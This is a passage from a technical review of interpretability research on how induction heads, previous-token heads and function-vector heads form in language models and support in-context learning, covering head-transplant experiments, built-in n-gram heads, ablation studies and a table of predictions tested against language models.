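None of this shows whether language models also go through an in-context unigram stage, in which they raise the probability of every token that has already appeared in the text but have not yet learned to use which token followed which. To find out, one would have to compare a model's predictions at early checkpoints with token counts from the current text.

### Do previous-token heads form first?

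In the timeline of Hoogland and colleagues, previous-token heads form before induction heads, and the Pythia checkpoints in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* show the same order. In the small models, by contrast, the second layer learns to match tokens before the first layer learns to attend to the previous token.

These observations don't show which head's weights were learned first, because they compare attention patterns, and the induction head's pattern has to appear second even if its weights were learned first. In the weights, Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that later formed the circuit began to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream during the second stage, before their attention patterns changed much. This shows that the connection between the layers forms early, but not which side of it forms first.

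The order may also really be reversed in language models. Attending to the previous token is useful in text even without an induction head, because it helps the model predict common three-token sequences. The model learns these sequences in the second stage, when some first-layer heads already attend more to the previous token. Previous-token heads may therefore have their own training signal, as they do in the copy task of Lavie and colleagues.

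Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, transplanted heads to test what each part contributes. They trained a model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English, copied parts of it into a randomly initialized model, and trained that model on 30 million words. All models got new embeddings, so the copied parts couldn't rely on the old vocabulary. The table shows how much each transplant improved perplexity (the exponential of the loss), as a share of the improvement from starting with the whole old model.

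| Parts copied | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six circuit heads | 79% |

Without the previous-token heads, the induction heads were hardly more useful than random ones. This supports the explanation drawn from the small models, that matching in the second layer can't help much until the first layer copies the right token. The previous-token heads were useful even without ready-made induction heads, either because new induction heads could then form faster or because the previous token helps with other predictions.

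The full circuit also included the first layer's MLP, which the small models leave out. The MLP supplied a vector that was the same at every position, which the previous-token heads needed in order to attend by position alone. When Fittschen and colleagues set the MLP's output to zero, the score of one previous-token head fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, the score was 1.00. Most small models have trainable scores for each distance or position, so they don't need this step and can't explain how long the step takes to learn.

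Fittschen and colleagues then wrote the whole circuit into a random model by hand, and this model got 102% of the benefit. The circuit's function is therefore enough to explain the head start, without any knowledge of English. But the head start shrinks as ordinary models form their own induction heads. Starting from the best English-trained models lowered perplexity by 45% after 10 million words of further training, but by only about 1% after 300 million.

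The transplants also provide evidence about where induction heads form. In the three-layer experiments of Musat and colleagues, the starting weights determined which layers contained the circuit. Fittschen and colleagues trained a 12-layer model three times from the same random weights, changing only the embeddings, tokenizer and data order. The three runs had no induction head in common. So in a model of this size, the layers' initial weights don't by themselves determine exactly where induction heads form.

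### Building n-gram heads into language models

If counting what followed earlier occurrences helps to predict text, giving a network a ready-made mechanism for it should lower the loss. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this after studying an artificial task closer to language than a Markov chain. Each sequence contained several strings generated by the same random automaton, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The network had to infer the automaton's rules from the strings.

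Transformers did much better on this task than recurrent and convolutional networks. The transformers' predictions were close to those from smoothed n-gram counts of the current sequence, and some of their heads matched several preceding tokens instead of one. Transformers therefore also use the counting strategies from the Markov-chain task on data that did not come from a short-memory Markov chain.

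Akyürek and colleagues then built such n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters. This lowered perplexity on SlimPajama, a large text collection, by up to 1.14 points, or 6.7%. Every type of model they tested improved, including transformers, which can form similar heads themselves. Ordinary training apparently either produces worse heads or produces them late. If the delay is the main reason, the benefit might fade with longer training, as it did for the transplanted circuits.

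### Other heads carry much of few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the loss on later tokens. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for the ability to perform a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow". An exact-copying induction head can't produce that answer, because "slow" doesn't appear in the prompt.

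In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, inserted the head's average output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

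Induction heads and function-vector heads overlapped little. In seven of twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, no head was in the top 2% for both scores. But heads that scored high on one measure usually scored fairly high on the other. This complicates ablation studies, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that work partly as function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt removed either induction heads or function-vector heads, each time sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

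The loss-based score gave the opposite result in models with at least 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads did more damage, though the difference shrank as model size increased. In the smallest models, neither ablation clearly differed from removing random heads. These results look inconsistent with the ablations of Olsson and colleagues, which used different models and a different method. Sparing some heads also makes them more likely to compensate for those removed.

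*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same split in three further models and suggests a reason for it. Removing induction heads did increasing damage later in a text, whereas the damage from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens. The in-context learning score subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so a mechanism that helps equally at both doesn't change the score.

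Models therefore learn to use long contexts at the phase change, but large models don't acquire most of their few-shot ability then. Function-vector heads emerge considerably later. Some start as induction heads, and their induction scores fall as their function-vector scores rise. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse, and they speculate that induction heads help the more complex function-vector mechanism to form. If so, the phase change would matter indirectly for few-shot learning, and the small models would explain an early step towards it.

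### The predictions of the small models

In the table, "untested" includes predictions for which the existing measurements can't distinguish between the possible answers.

| Prediction | Status in language models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary small transformer needs two attention layers | Confirmed | Only one-layer models lacked the phase change in the study by Olsson and colleagues |
| Supplying the previous-token step makes the head form sooner | Confirmed | Mixed keys brought the phase change forward in two-layer models (Olsson and colleagues) |
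| The head can appear suddenly without a change in the data | Confirmed | Influential samples from before and after the jump worked during it (Chen and colleagues) |
| Networks learn global bigrams before they form an induction head | Confirmed in a two-layer model | Timeline of Hoogland and colleagues |
| The width of the vectors doesn't affect the waiting time | Confirmed for model size overall | No detectable effect from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters (Aoyama and colleagues) |
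| Longer contexts delay the head | Contradicted for most contexts up to 2,048 tokens | Fewer updates with longer contexts, with signs of a reversal at the longest (Aoyama and colleagues) |
| In-context learning fades with long training | Contradicted for the loss-based score | The score stayed constant after the phase change (Olsson and colleagues), though some individual heads lost their induction behaviour (Yin and Steinhardt) |
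| Starting weights determine where the circuit forms | Contradicted for the layers' weights alone | Different locations from the same initial layers (Fittschen and colleagues) |
| More repetition brings the onset forward | Untested with enough settings | A non-significant trend in the predicted direction (Aoyama and colleagues) |
| The second layer learns to match before the first layer attends to the previous token | Untested | Attention patterns show the opposite order but can't reveal when the second layer's weights learned |
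| An in-context unigram stage comes before the bigram stage | Untested | Existing timelines track global statistics |
| Memorized pairs slow the induction head | Untested in natural text | Artificial data suggest that global bigrams might even help (Aoyama and colleagues) |
| Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait | Untested | No comparison in these language models |
| The previous-token head appears abruptly as the amount of data grows | Untested | Checkpoints follow one model through training, while the theory compares fully trained models |
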